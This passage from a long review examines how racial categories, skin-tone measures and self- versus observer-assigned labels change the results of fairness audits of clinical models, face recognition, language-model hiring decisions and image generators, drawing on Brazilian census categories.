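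Small groups also vary more by chance. Movva and colleagues allowed for this by shrinking the coarse groups to the average size of the fine ones. The same nine combinations still varied more within coarse groups than between them. They also found that group size did not explain how well the models predicted admission or critical outcomes. The fine groups differed in their illnesses, how often they had each outcome, and how well particular symptoms predicted those outcomes.

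#### Brazilians in the White group

The study groups "Brazilian" under White. If the warehouse worker moved to Boston and ticked that option, the study would count him as White, and it would do the same for a preto colleague who ticked it.

For all three outcomes, the models had a lower area under the precision–recall curve for the 820 Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole. This measure summarises how well a model finds the patients who have an outcome without flagging too many others, but it also depends on how common the outcome is. A model that ranked patients at random would score about 0.45 in a group where 45% are admitted and about 0.30 in a group where 30% are. The hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than White patients as a whole, so a model could score lower for them even if it worked equally well for both groups.

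Another of the four measures, the probability that the score ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, avoids this problem. On this measure, no group within White differed significantly from White patients as a whole in the predictions of admission or of death and intensive care, although at least one did for return visits. The fine category revealed a gap for Brazilians, but how serious it looks depends on the measure.

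The model also missed a larger share of the Brazilians who needed admission and raised fewer false alarms about those who didn't. Movva and colleagues say that it underestimated Brazilians' risk. That may be right, but the same pattern can arise when every score is accurate. If a group has fewer serious cases, its scores will tend to be lower, and a larger share of its patients who need admission will fall below a shared cut-off.

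Patients supplied all the labels, so this is good evidence about coarse and fine categories but not about who should classify. Movva and colleagues note that race in American health records is often wrong or missing. An auditor would need records with both the patient's answer and a clerk's entry to find out how much that matters.

### Skin tone and ancestry in the same photographs

Each fine group in the Boston study is part of a single coarse group, so using the fine groups doesn't move anyone from one coarse group to another. Skin tone and ancestry divide people differently, because people with ancestors from the same continent can have very different skin tones. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) makes it possible to compare the two. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial Intelligence*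 (2025).

The people in the photographs supplied most of the personal labels themselves. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants reported their pronouns, their natural skin tone and the regions of the world their ancestors came from. Reviewers could check these answers only for systematic errors. Participants also reported their apparent skin tone in each photograph, but reviewers could change that answer if they thought it was wrong.

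FHIBE has no race labels. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, say the team avoided socially constructed concepts such as race and ethnicity to make the labels less subjective. As a result, an auditor can't use FHIBE to compare self-identified race with the race an observer sees.

A dataset that avoided race categories still had inconsistent skin-tone labels. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared labels from two of the companies that collected the photographs with those of in-house experts. When the companies and experts chose apparent skin tones from six colour samples, their choices matched for only 53% of one company's images and 48% of the other's. The team generally considered agreement above 75% acceptable.

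Xiang and colleagues then ran existing computer-vision models on the photographs and grouped the results by each attribute. The table shows average recall, a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and precisely a model finds the faces or people in a picture. Skin types run from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

| Task and model | Type VI | Type I | Africa | Asia | Europe | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
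| Finding faces, MTCNN | 63 | 68 | 64 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Finding faces, RetinaFace | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Finding people, Faster R-CNN | 92 | 88 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 82 |
| Outlining people, Mask2Former | 96 | 93 | 96 | 94 | 93 | 86 |

Classifying people by skin tone or by ancestry mostly leads to the same conclusion. MTCNN, an older model, is 5 points worse at finding the faces of people with the darkest skin than of people with the lightest, and 5 points worse for people with African ancestry than for people with European ancestry. RetinaFace shows no gap under either classification. In the last two rows, where the task is different, the gap reverses under both classifications, and people with the darkest skin or African ancestry get better results than people with the lightest skin or European ancestry.

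The size of the gap depends more on which groups the auditor compares. By skin tone, MTCNN did best on type II, at 72, so the widest gap is 9 points. By ancestry, it did best on Asia, and the widest gap is 7 points.

The low scores for Oceania in the last two rows appear only when people are grouped by ancestry. An auditor who grouped them by skin tone would spread them among much larger groups and miss the difference. But the Oceania results come from only 96 images. At FHIBE's average of about six images for each main participant, those images may show fewer than 20 people, and a few awkward poses or cluttered backgrounds could lower the score. That is a reason to collect more photographs before concluding that the models work badly for people from Oceania.

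Xiang and colleagues also tested four person-detection models on FACET, a photo collection in which annotators rated skin tone. All four did slightly worse on people with the darkest skin than on those with the lightest, the opposite of the FHIBE result. The two collections differ in their people, photographs and source of labels, so it is unclear whether the different labels caused the reversal.

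### Two definitions of dark skin

The two classifications in FHIBE measure different things, whereas Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, compared two ways of measuring skin tone. They trained a small image classifier to sort faces into eight expressions, such as surprise and fear, and tested it on 2,864 photographs from the AffectNet collection. They then divided the same results into light, medium and dark groups twice, once by the individual typology angle (ITA), which depends on lightness and yellowness, and once by lightness and hue.

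The next table shows the classifier's precision for the dark group under each method. Precision is the percentage of its labels that were right, so 83 for surprise means that 83% of the faces it labelled as surprised had that label in the collection.

| Expression | Dark by ITA | Dark by lightness and hue |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 83 | 12 |
| Happiness | 70 | 33 |
| Sadness | 60 | 29 |
| Contempt | 60 | 60 |
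| Anger | 25 | 33 |
| Neutral | 13 | 25 |
| Fear | 50 | 78 |
| Disgust | 67 | 100 |

An auditor who grouped people by ITA would report that the classifier recognises surprise well on dark skin, while an auditor who used lightness and hue would report that it hardly ever recognises it. For fear and disgust, the auditor using lightness and hue would report the better result on dark skin. Over all expressions, the largest gap between skin-tone groups in the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, was 0.050 by ITA and 0.080 by lightness and hue.

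This design is right for the question, but there are too few data to answer it. Only 52 of the 2,864 photographs were dark by lightness and hue, and these were spread over eight expressions. The published figures for surprise are consistent with 5 correct labels out of 6 in the ITA group and 1 out of 8 in the other. The 100% figure for disgust is consistent with a single correct label. The classifier was also only about 40% accurate overall.

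Cabanas and colleagues chose the cut-offs by hand, and the two sets don't correspond. They counted a face as dark if its ITA was below 30° under the first method, or if its lightness (L*) was below 37 under the second. Skin with an L* of 55 and a typical amount of yellow has an ITA of about 15°, so it is dark by the first rule and medium by the second. The second method uses hue only in an extra rule that moves certain brown colours into the dark group, so the comparison is mostly between two lightness-based cut-offs. Thong and colleagues' face-verification test separated red from yellow skin, but it had too few errors to establish whether hue matters.

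The results are also hard to reconcile with the published rules. Any colour that is dark under the second method, including the added browns, has an L* below 50. Its ITA is negative as long as the skin has some yellow in it, so it should be dark by ITA too. The dark group under ITA should therefore contain everyone in the second method's dark group, plus some lighter people.

In that case, the ITA group would include at least seven faces that the classifier wrongly labelled as surprised. For the group's precision to reach 83%, the classifier would have had to be right about more than 83% of its surprise labels for the additional, lighter faces. That seems unlikely, because its precision for surprise across the whole test set was 38%. Some photographs may have had a blue cast, which can give dark skin a misleadingly high ITA, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Either way, part of the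 difference between the two columns probably has little to do with skin tone.

Cabanas and colleagues suggest that the gap may be larger under lightness and hue because that method groups people more accurately, and that earlier audits based on ITA may have understated the harm to people with dark skin. That is possible, but they had no instrument readings or self-reports to show which method sorted people correctly. They also write that ITA may offer "marginally improved fairness", but the classifier made the same predictions under both groupings, so the change in grouping can't have made it fairer.

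### Face recognition with one label per person

Tests of face recognition have mostly used whatever label came with the photographs. In tests published in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grouped American mugshots by the race listed in police records. Its photographs from immigration applications and border crossings had no race labels, so it grouped them by country of birth.

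NIST looked at false positives, in which a system treats two different people as the same person. In the mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians. In the application photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, although some systems developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Both results show large differences between groups, but comparing them can't isolate the effect of the labels, because the people and the photographs changed too. Country of birth would also be nearly useless for the warehouse worker, since Brazilians of every colour would fall in one group.

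A newer test uses Brazil's census categories. Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, collected public videos of 5,103 elected Brazilian politicians, who had declared their colour or race to the electoral authority using those categories. The researchers tested whether a face-recognition model could match each of 547,519 video frames to the right person among 70,861 official portraits.

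The model named the right person first for 95.4% of frames. Diano and colleagues divided the frames into easy, medium and hard, and the model was right for 99.97% of the easy frames, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.1% of the hard ones. It did almost perfectly for every group on the easy and medium frames. On the hard frames, it did best for brancos, next best for pretos and pardos, with very similar results for both, and worst for amarelos and indígenas.

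The order changed when the researchers used a test in which the right person might not be among the portraits. The model was then most accurate for indígenas and least accurate for amarelos. The people and their categories were the same, so the change came from the test. An auditor who reported only one test could describe the model as either especially bad or especially good at recognising Indigenous politicians.

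#### Difficulty defined by the outcome

Diano and colleagues conclude that an auditor should interpret gaps between groups together with image quality. But they measured difficulty by a model's score for how similar each frame was to the same person's portrait, rather than by blur, resolution or head angle, and called a frame hard if it scored 0.30 or less. Face recognition works by comparing those scores, so a hard frame is close to being a frame the system has already failed on. The hard frames make up 5% of the total and contain about 88% of the wrong matches.

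Grouping frames by difficulty can hide a gap in accuracy between groups of people. Suppose a system is correct on 99.5% of easy and medium frames and 19% of hard ones, whichever group the person belongs to. If 4% of brancos' frames and 8% of indígenas' frames get low similarity scores and so count as hard, overall accuracy is 96.3% for brancos and 93.1% for indígenas. An auditor who compared the groups only within each difficulty level would find no gap.

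When the model had to say whether two pictures showed the same person, it scored 0.44 on hard frames, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. The definition largely explains this low score, because the hard set keeps only the same-person pairs that look least alike. Diano and colleagues instead see the score as a collapse in performance on badly degraded images. An auditor could avoid this selection effect by measuring blur, resolution and head angle directly.

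The videos had also passed through a face detector, RetinaFace, so any face it missed was left out of the test. Diano and colleagues think they underestimated the gaps as a result. The underestimate may be small, since RetinaFace found faces about equally well across skin tones and ancestries in FHIBE, though FHIBE's photographs are probably clearer than compressed video.

#### Adding a second classification

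UFPR-PEs records only self-declared categories, not observers' classifications or skin tone, so it can't be used to test whether the model treats pardos differently depending on whether others see them as white or brown. Diano and colleagues present official self-declarations as less noisy than annotators' labels, but warn that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what politicians declare. Brazilian candidates sometimes change their declared race between elections.

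The missing classifications would not be hard to add. Sant'Anna and colleagues have already measured skin tone in official photographs of Brazilian candidates, and UFPR-PEs contains an official portrait of every politician in the test. Researchers could measure lightness in those portraits and ask several annotators to assign each face a census category. They could then regroup the model's existing matches under each classification.

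Auditors could not measure hue in any greyscale portraits, and differences in lighting would add errors to the lightness readings. Even so, with more than 5,000 people, such an audit would be a much stronger test than the 52 dark faces in *TrustSkin*. It would also directly test whether a face-recognition gap between brancos and pardos depends on who decides which people are pardo.

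## How are groups defined when a test uses names or generated images?

FHIBE and UFPR-PEs contain photographs of real people, who could say how they identify, but auditors of language models and image generators often have nobody to ask. To test a hiring model, an auditor might submit an invented application under different names. To test an image generator, the auditor asks for pictures of "a person" and then decides which race the faces appear to be. Invented applicants and generated faces have no ancestry or self-identification to check a label against, so their group depends entirely on how people or models perceive the name or face.

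### What a name signals

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models make decisions about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. They prepared 48 short profiles with no name, age, pronoun or location, and submitted each under six names, one for each combination of gender (male or female) and race or ethnicity (white, Black or Hispanic). The names included Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez. Only the name changed between versions of a profile, so any consistent difference in the decisions must come from the names.

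The researchers checked what the 30 names signal by showing them, without profiles, to ten volunteers. The volunteers and four language models identified the intended race every time, while people agree far less about faces. Agreement about the names was so high because the researchers chose ones with strong racial associations, so their test leaves out anyone whose name reveals little about race.

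The volunteers also rated Black names as lower in social status 56% of the time, but never rated white names that way. They found Black names less familiar, rating them 3.01 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.95 for both white and Hispanic names. If a model scored Lakisha Washington below Emily Walsh, it might be responding to race, to assumed poverty or to an uncommon name. To separate race from status, an auditor would need Black and white names that people associate with the same status.

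The volunteers also took the Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad in 95% of ratings, and never did so for the other names. A hiring model might score Jose Rodriguez lower because it associates his name with needing a work permit. Morla and colleagues therefore don't interpret their Hispanic results as effects of race.

### How the number of groups affects the gap

Morla and colleagues had to correct their first result. For each profile, they had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with how much the score changed when they submitted the same application twice. The gap was about 2.4 times as large as the change, which they initially took as evidence of substantial disparity.

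Six random scores usually have a wider range than two. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gap between the highest and lowest is 1.13σ for two scores and 2.53σ for six. The second gap is 2.25 times the first, so chance explains nearly all of the apparent disparity.

The same arithmetic applies whenever an auditor adds categories. If the noise in every group's score has the same standard deviation, σ, the average chance gap between brancos and negros is 1.13σ. Splitting negros into pardos and pretos raises the average chance gap between the highest and lowest groups to 1.69σ, and using all five census categories raises it to 2.33σ. An auditor who finds a wider gap with finer categories should compare it with the chance gap for the same number of groups.

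The corrected analysis covers 7,909 decisions by three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The models received up to five versions of the instructions. For example, one version told them to decide directly, and another told them to imagine a panel discussion first. Each decision was a single reply made without tools, although the benchmark's name refers to agents.

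The researchers tested 34 combinations of model, task and instruction. For each one, they shuffled the six name labels within every profile 10,000 times to see how often chance would separate the groups' average scores as much as the real labels did. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a difference in four combinations, all in hiring. In all four, white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group.

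The largest difference in decisions was also small in absolute terms, at seven applications. With one set of instructions, Sonnet advanced 24 of 48 applications with white men's names (50.0%) and 31 of 48 with Black women's names (64.6%). Each group had 48 applications because Sonnet saw 24 profiles twice.

Of their findings, Morla and colleagues most expect a replication to overturn the direction of the effect. In its favour, they report that white men's names came last in both halves of the hiring profiles, which would happen by chance 2.8% of the time. But nobody had predicted this result, and the chance that both halves would put the same group last, whichever group it was, is about 17%. The design also can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of the five names that represent it.

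No combination in lending or triage showed a difference. But the test used 12 profiles per task, so at least half the time it would miss an effect half the size of the noise between repeated calls.

Other name audits have reached different results. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), one audit found that models gave the least advantageous advice to people with Black women's names, and another found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in hiring, lending and triage applications, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after statistical correction. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants affected the results about as much as the names did.

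Models respond to names more consistently when they judge character than when they assess job applicants. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated texts with Black names as more aggressive. Seventeen rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, but 18 rated them as less confident. These counts don't measure how large the shifts were. Hiring results may be less consistent because a job application lists qualifications, while a short text gives little evidence of someone's confidence.

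### Dialect and stated categories

Dialect can also imply a group. An auditor can write the same message in African American English and in standard American English and compare the model's decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which dialect alone led models to make racist decisions. But dialect also signals region, class and schooling. Changing it changes much of the wording, so a model may be responding to unfamiliar grammar as well as to race.

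Names and dialect are harder to use as cues to colour in Brazil. Most Brazilian surnames are Iberian, so an applicant called Silva could be branco, pardo or preto. Dialect can affect how a model treats speakers only if the model can tell the varieties apart. *Performance in a dialectal profiling task of LLMs* (Freitag, 2024) used prompts to study how four models, including the Brazilian model Sabiá-2, distinguish varieties of Brazilian Portuguese. Even if a model can distinguish them, an auditor would need evidence that Brazilians associate a variety with a colour and not just with a region.

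An auditor can avoid this difficulty by stating the category in the application, with a line such as "colour or race: parda". The auditor then knows which group is named and can use census categories that no surname conveys. The common surname Silva becomes useful, because the auditor can keep it and change only the stated colour, holding constant whatever the name implies about status or origin. The test is also realistic for a model that reads Brazilian personnel files, because the law requires those files to record race.

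However, stating the category may hide a model's bias. Developers train models to avoid open discrimination, so a model might treat an applicant described as preto fairly and still penalise someone whose race it infers. Morla and colleagues cite a related finding by Karvonen and Marks that telling models not to discriminate in hiring reduced disparities in simple scenarios but stopped working when the prompts included realistic detail.

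Tests that only imply a person's race are closer to ordinary job applications, which seldom state it. But when such a test finds no gap between groups, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have treated the groups equally or may not have detected the cue. Morla and colleagues reduced this doubt by asking models what race each name suggested, though a model that can answer that question doesn't necessarily use the answer when it scores an application.

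Signaling race through names and stating it outright can give different results for the same profiles. A gap that appears only with names could come from the names' familiarity or the status they suggest. It could also come from race, if the model handles race more carefully when it is stated. A gap that appears only with stated categories suggests that the model responds to the stated category but either doesn't infer race from the names or doesn't act on what it infers.

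### Labelling generated faces

Auditors of image generators can also either state a group or imply it, but they then have to classify the generated faces. Mucher and colleagues implied race through surnames, places and occupations, with prompts such as "a person with the last name Charles" and "a person from Baltimore". They made 100 images for each of 150 prompts with three generators: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each face as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

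Two of the researchers also classified 300 of the images. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79, and their average agreement with Gemini was 0.72. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.46 on a similar measure. Gemini often labeled faces as Hispanic when the researchers saw them as white.

Mucher and colleagues compared each generator's racial mix with US census figures using total variation distance, the smallest share of images that would have to change racial category to match the census. The average distance was 31% for Flux and Imagen and 45% for Stable Diffusion.

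The generators ranked differently on skin tone. Stable Diffusion produced the darkest and most varied skin, and Imagen the lightest and least varied. Both rankings can hold because a generator can miss the census shares by producing too many people of colour as well as too few, and Stable Diffusion produced too few white faces compared with the census. An auditor who reported only the distance from the census could make the generator with the widest range of skin tones look the least inclusive.

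The skin tone of faces labelled "Black" also varied widely between generators. Faces that Gemini labelled Black had an average lightness (L*) of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's images, 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's.

The comparison with the census has another weakness, because people choose their own category in the census while Gemini classifies faces by appearance. In the survey by Jones and colleagues, 27% of people who identified as Hispanic said others usually took them for white. Suppose 20% of a population identifies as Hispanic and a generator reproduces that population's faces perfectly. If Gemini labels 27% of the Hispanic faces as white, the distance from the census will be 5.4%, even though the generator made no error. Comparisons between generators are safer because the same classifier labels all the images.

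#### When race and skin tone conflict

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* used prompts that imply no group, such as "a person" and "someone", to see whom two image generators draw by default. The program DeepFace assigned race to 3,200 images. Separate software corrected the lighting, measured the skin colour and matched it to the nearest shade on several scales. The table gives results for race and Fitzpatrick skin type. The skin-type figures are calculated from the published percentages for each prompt.

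| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled Black | 0 images | 38 images |
| Skin type I or II (lightest) | 55% | 92% |
| Skin type V or VI (darkest) | about 33 images | 0 images |

The two generators look almost equally white when the people in their images are classified by race, and only GPT produced anyone labelled Black. However, Gemini's people have clearly darker skin tones. An auditor could therefore call either generator less diverse, depending on the measure.

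The two measures also conflict on individual images. Only about four of GPT's images had skin darker than type III, so at least 34 of the 38 faces labelled Black had skin that the other software classed as type III or lighter. None of Gemini's roughly 33 faces with the darkest skin types were labelled Black. The fact that some Black people have light skin is unlikely to explain nearly all of these cases. DeepFace may have mislabelled the faces, or the lighting correction may have changed their skin too much. The images are public, so other researchers could check these 71 or so faces.

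The study suggests that make-up may have affected the colour readings, since blush makes skin redder and the generators draw it mostly on women. About 94% of Gemini's people looked female, compared with 29% of GPT's. But make-up probably doesn't explain why Gemini's people are darker, because GPT's people had their lightest average skin tone on the Monk scale when the prompt was "someone", the only prompt for which GPT drew mostly women.

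Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, stated the group in the prompt instead. Their system can use occupational statistics by race to turn "a doctor" into a set of prompts, such as "a doctor who is Black or African American", in proportions that match the statistics. They then scored the pictures by skin tone, because they did not think anyone could reliably tell race from a generated face. Since race and skin tone don't correspond one to one, they measured how closely the pictures matched the target only when the target was a mix of skin tones. For racial targets, they reported only whether skin tones shifted in the expected direction.

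When a prompt specifies a group, it tests whether an image generator can draw that group on request. Testing whom the generator draws by default requires prompts that don't specify a group, and a generator could do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Where Brazilians fit in the LAION-400M labels

Auditors have also begun to label the people in the collections of captioned pictures that developers use to train image generators. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million images of people, cropped from one such collection gathered from the web. Their categories were Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White, plus "unclear". A table in the paper lists Brazil under Latino.

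That doesn't mean that they labelled every Brazilian Latino. They used the list only to find training examples for a classifier. Suppose the collection included a photograph of the warehouse worker with "Brazil" in its caption:

1. The word "Brazil" would make his picture a candidate example of a Latino person.
2. Three models would each judge his race from the picture. The researchers would keep it only if all three chose Latino.
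3. The classifier would learn from a sample of the pictures that passed, with 25,000 in each category.
4. The finished classifier would label everyone in the collection, including him, by appearance alone.

The list still affects what the classifier learns. If the models labeled the worker white or Black, his picture would fail the second step because the label would not match the keyword. It could become a White or Black example only if the caption also contained a matching keyword, such as "Black". The researchers made an exception for the United States, which counts as a keyword for both White and Black. A picture of a Black American, but not a Black Brazilian, can therefore become a training example when the caption's only keyword is the country's name.

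Only 2.7% of the Latino candidates passed the second step, compared with 33.5% of the Black candidates, so the classifier learned the category "Latino" from a small minority of faces that three models all rated as typical. When Girrbach and colleagues tested it on faces that had passed the same filter, it recognised 91% of the Latino faces. Its accuracy is probably lower on ordinary pictures. On a broader sample, two human annotators often disagreed about whether a person was Latino or White, and sometimes about whether a person was Latino or Black.

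The paper doesn't discuss Brazil's own categories, but its classifier would probably label many pretos Black, and brancos either White or Latino. Pardos could end up in almost any category, including "unclear", which accounts for more than half of the labels. An auditor couldn't convert these labels back into branco, pardo and preto.

This limits what an auditor can learn about Brazilians from the labels. For example, Girrbach and colleagues found that Latino people appeared with crime-related captions 19% more often than their share of the collection would predict, Black people 51% more often, and white people 22% less often. Brazilians may be in all three groups, so the Latino figure is not an estimate for Brazilians as a whole. To get one, an auditor could select the pictures whose captions mention Brazil and ask Brazilian annotators to assign census categories.

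## Which classification fits which harm?

Suppose an auditor could ask every Brazilian in a set of photographs for their census category, and could also pay annotators to assign one. The auditor would still have to decide which answer to use. One rule is to base the choice on how the harm occurs. Under this rule, the auditor identifies who or what reacts to a person and records what they react to.

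Hanna and colleagues present a table, adapted from Roth's work, that pairs ways of recording race with the outcomes they suit. An observer's first impression suits racial profiling, because an officer who stops a stranger has little other information. An impression formed after hearing someone's accent or reading their surname suits discrimination in workplaces and housing. A form with fixed options suits birth, death and disease rates, while an open question about identity suits voting and social networks. Hanna and colleagues warn that a measure unrelated to the process behind a disparity can make the disparity look smaller than it is.

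The rule gives different answers for a camera that fails on dark skin, a hiring model trained on managers' judgements, a credit model that tracks neighbourhoods, and a chatbot that demeans a group its user belongs to.

### A camera that fails on dark skin

A camera responds to the light that skin reflects, regardless of how the person identifies, so the auditor should measure skin colour. Auditors in Brazil and the United States can also measure it the same way without first agreeing on a list of races.

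Annotators' racial labels are a less direct measure than skin tone of what image software picks up. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) uses such labels but adds skin tone to assess what the software picks up. Hanna and colleagues suggest that phenotype and race as judged by appearance are equivalent for image software, because it has only visible traits to work with. But an image also includes clothes, make-up and a background, and a skin tone measurement doesn't capture these, or hair and facial features.

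Skin colour is also less useful for finding out which social groups are harmed. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which work less well for Black patients than for white ones. Suppose an oximeter misses 20% of low-oxygen cases in people with dark skin and 5% in everyone else, a gap of 15 percentage points. If 60% of the Black patients with low oxygen have dark skin, and none of the white ones do, the device misses 14% of cases in Black patients and 5% in white patients, so the gap by race is 9 points. A health service needs this figure to know how much worse the device works for Black patients, while an engineer looking for the fault needs the 15-point gap.

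### A hiring model trained on managers' judgements

If managers gave workers lower ratings because they saw them as non-white, a model trained on those ratings can repeat the bias. The auditor should group the workers in the training data by how their managers saw them, because that perception led to the lower ratings. Suppose a worker identifies as pardo but his manager saw him as branco. An audit by self-identification would count his ratings with those of the pardo workers, which would make the manager's treatment of workers he saw as pardo look better than it was.

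Skin tone is a poor substitute for the manager's perception, especially in graduate jobs. Sant'Anna and colleagues found that skin tone affected how employers classified workers about 15% less for those with a university education than for those who had not finished high school.

How well a worker is doing can affect how the manager perceives the worker's race. Hanna and colleagues cite American research by Saperstein and Penner, who found that people may describe themselves as lighter after their income rises and as darker after they lose a job or go to prison. Benthall and Haynes note that critics attribute this pattern to measurement error. If managers' perceptions shift in a similar way, a manager may promote a worker and then come to see that worker as white, and the promotion will look like evidence that the manager favours whites. An auditor can reduce this problem by using a classification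 made before the rating.

The rule leads to a different classification once the model is in use. New applicants' files don't record how a manager would see their race, so the model can reproduce the managers' bias only through details that correlated with being seen as non-white, such as a school or an address. The harm then falls on anyone whose file has those details, including some people whom every manager would see as white. Observer classification doesn't identify that group, so the auditor also needs to compare applicants by school and address.

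### A credit model that tracks neighbourhoods

A credit model that relies on postal codes reacts to where people live. The best-fitting variable is therefore the neighbourhood, described by its racial make-up. Benthall and Haynes discuss a standard measure of how far two groups live apart, the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |w_i / W − b_i / B|

Here w_i and b_i are the numbers of white and Black people in area i, and W and B are their totals across all areas. D is 0 if both groups are spread across the areas in the same proportions, and 1 if they never share an area.

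The index also limits how large a gap in approval rates a location-based model can produce. Suppose a lender has 500 white and 500 Black applicants living in two areas. One area has 400 of the white applicants and 100 of the Black applicants, and the other has the rest. D is 0.6. If the model approves everyone in the mostly white area and nobody in the other, it approves 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, a gap of 60 points. No rule based only on these areas can produce a larger gap. If an auditor finds a gap clearly above 60 points, something besides the area must be affecting the decisions. The auditor has to use the same areas as the model, because dividing a city more finely can raise D but can't lower it.

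Grouping applicants by neighbourhood misses differences in treatment between neighbours. It also doesn't show how many non-white people the model harms, since some live in mostly white areas and some white people live in mostly non-white ones. For that, the auditor needs each applicant's own racial category. Self-identification is the practical choice in Brazil because the census figures for each area are based on it.

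### A chatbot that demeans its user's group

A chatbot that demeans pardos hurts users who consider themselves pardo, whatever race their employers have recorded. The auditor should therefore ask users how they identify and accept their answers, because telling people who they are would be close to the harm the audit is meant to detect.

Self-identification also has practical advantages. Most official statistics use it, so an auditor can compare a system's users with the wider population. It can also predict inequality well. Howell and Emerson, cited by Hanna and colleagues, compared five ways to record race in the United States and found that a five-category measure of self-identified race explained the most variation in income, housing and health. That result may not hold in Brazil, where in 1995 interviewers' classifications predicted income better than self-identification did.

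When the harm is a hurtful remark about a group, an open question about how people identify fits better than a form with fixed categories. A man who calls himself moreno but ticks pardo on the census may not feel that a remark about pardos is aimed at him, though a remark about morenos might hurt him.

Asking users how they identify misses people who never use the chatbot. A manager who reads demeaning text about pardos might treat a worker worse because he sees the worker as pardo, and that harm depends on the manager's perception. If the chatbot gives worse answers to people whose names or dialect suggest a group, the harm depends on what the chatbot infers. An auditor who looked only at self-identification could miss users whose group the chatbot had inferred wrongly.

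### When a harm has several paths

One classification may not be enough when a system and a person both affect the outcome. For example, a bank might have a face-matching camera at the door and a guard who can overrule it. The camera wrongly rejects 20% of customers with dark skin and 5% of those with light skin. The guard overrules the camera for every rejected customer he sees as white, and for nobody else.

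The table shows how many customers the bank turns away if there are 100 in each combination.

| | Guard sees as white | Guard sees as non-white | Rate by skin colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 0 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Dark skin | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| Rate by guard's perception | 0% | 12.5% | |

The gap is 7.5 points by skin colour and 12.5 points by the guard's perception. The auditor has to use both classifications together to find that the bank turns away 20% of the dark-skinned customers whom the guard sees as non-white.

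Auditors often don't know how a system causes harm, and may be doing the audit to find out. An auditor who chooses observer classification because managers probably discriminate by sight has assumed part of the answer. If the model instead penalises certain schools, the auditor may find only a small gap and wrongly clear the model.

Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures of race where possible. Comparing the results can offer clues about which measure fits the harm. But the classification with the largest gap isn't necessarily the one that matches the path to the harm, because its gap may be larger only because it contains less random error. Data on living conditions can also help. Were and colleagues describe a model of hospital deaths whose predictions for Black patients improved when researchers added information such as location, income and education. This suggests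 the original model had left out conditions that affected those patients' risk, but we can't tell from this which condition mattered most.

### Does measuring race entrench it?

The rule assumes that auditors should classify people by race at all. Benthall and Haynes see American racial categories as a ranking with whites at the top. They think a system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality, but one that uses racial labels, even to make decisions fairer, treats an unequal social position as if it were a personal trait. Once racial labels are on file, someone can also use them to discriminate.

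An alternative is to base the groups on segregation. Software searches for the differences in appearance, class and national origin that divide neighbourhoods or social networks. The groups can change as a city changes, and a developer in Brazil would not have to use American categories.

These groups suit the credit model, but Hanna and colleagues' objection that people act on race itself applies to the hiring model. It is also hard to check whether the software has found the right groups. In a city where income divides neighbourhoods more sharply than colour does, the software might separate rich areas from poor ones and miss a racial gap within each. An auditor could discover this only by comparing the software's groups with some record of race.

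The COMPAS tool did not use race as an input, so ProPublica could find the racial gap in its errors only because the sheriff's office had recorded defendants' race. In medicine, too, Were and colleagues warn that simply discarding race can do more harm than using it.

The loss would be much larger if a government stopped collecting the data. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) summarises the journalist Paul Starr's warning about proposals to drop race questions from the 2030 US census and end employers' reports on the race and sex of their staff. Without the census figures, researchers would have less reliable population counts for calculating each group's birth, death and disease rates. The employers' reports cover about 50 million workers, so ending them would make trends in job segregation harder to follow. This is a strong argument against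 ignoring race, but Benthall and Haynes also reject that option. They disagree with Hanna and colleagues about what to measure instead.

### Can an auditor separate race from schooling or behaviour?

Tracing a path also assumes that an auditor can distinguish harm through race from harm through, say, schooling. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) question that assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, using the example of sex. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within each department the rates were about equal. Women had applied more often to departments that were harder to get into.

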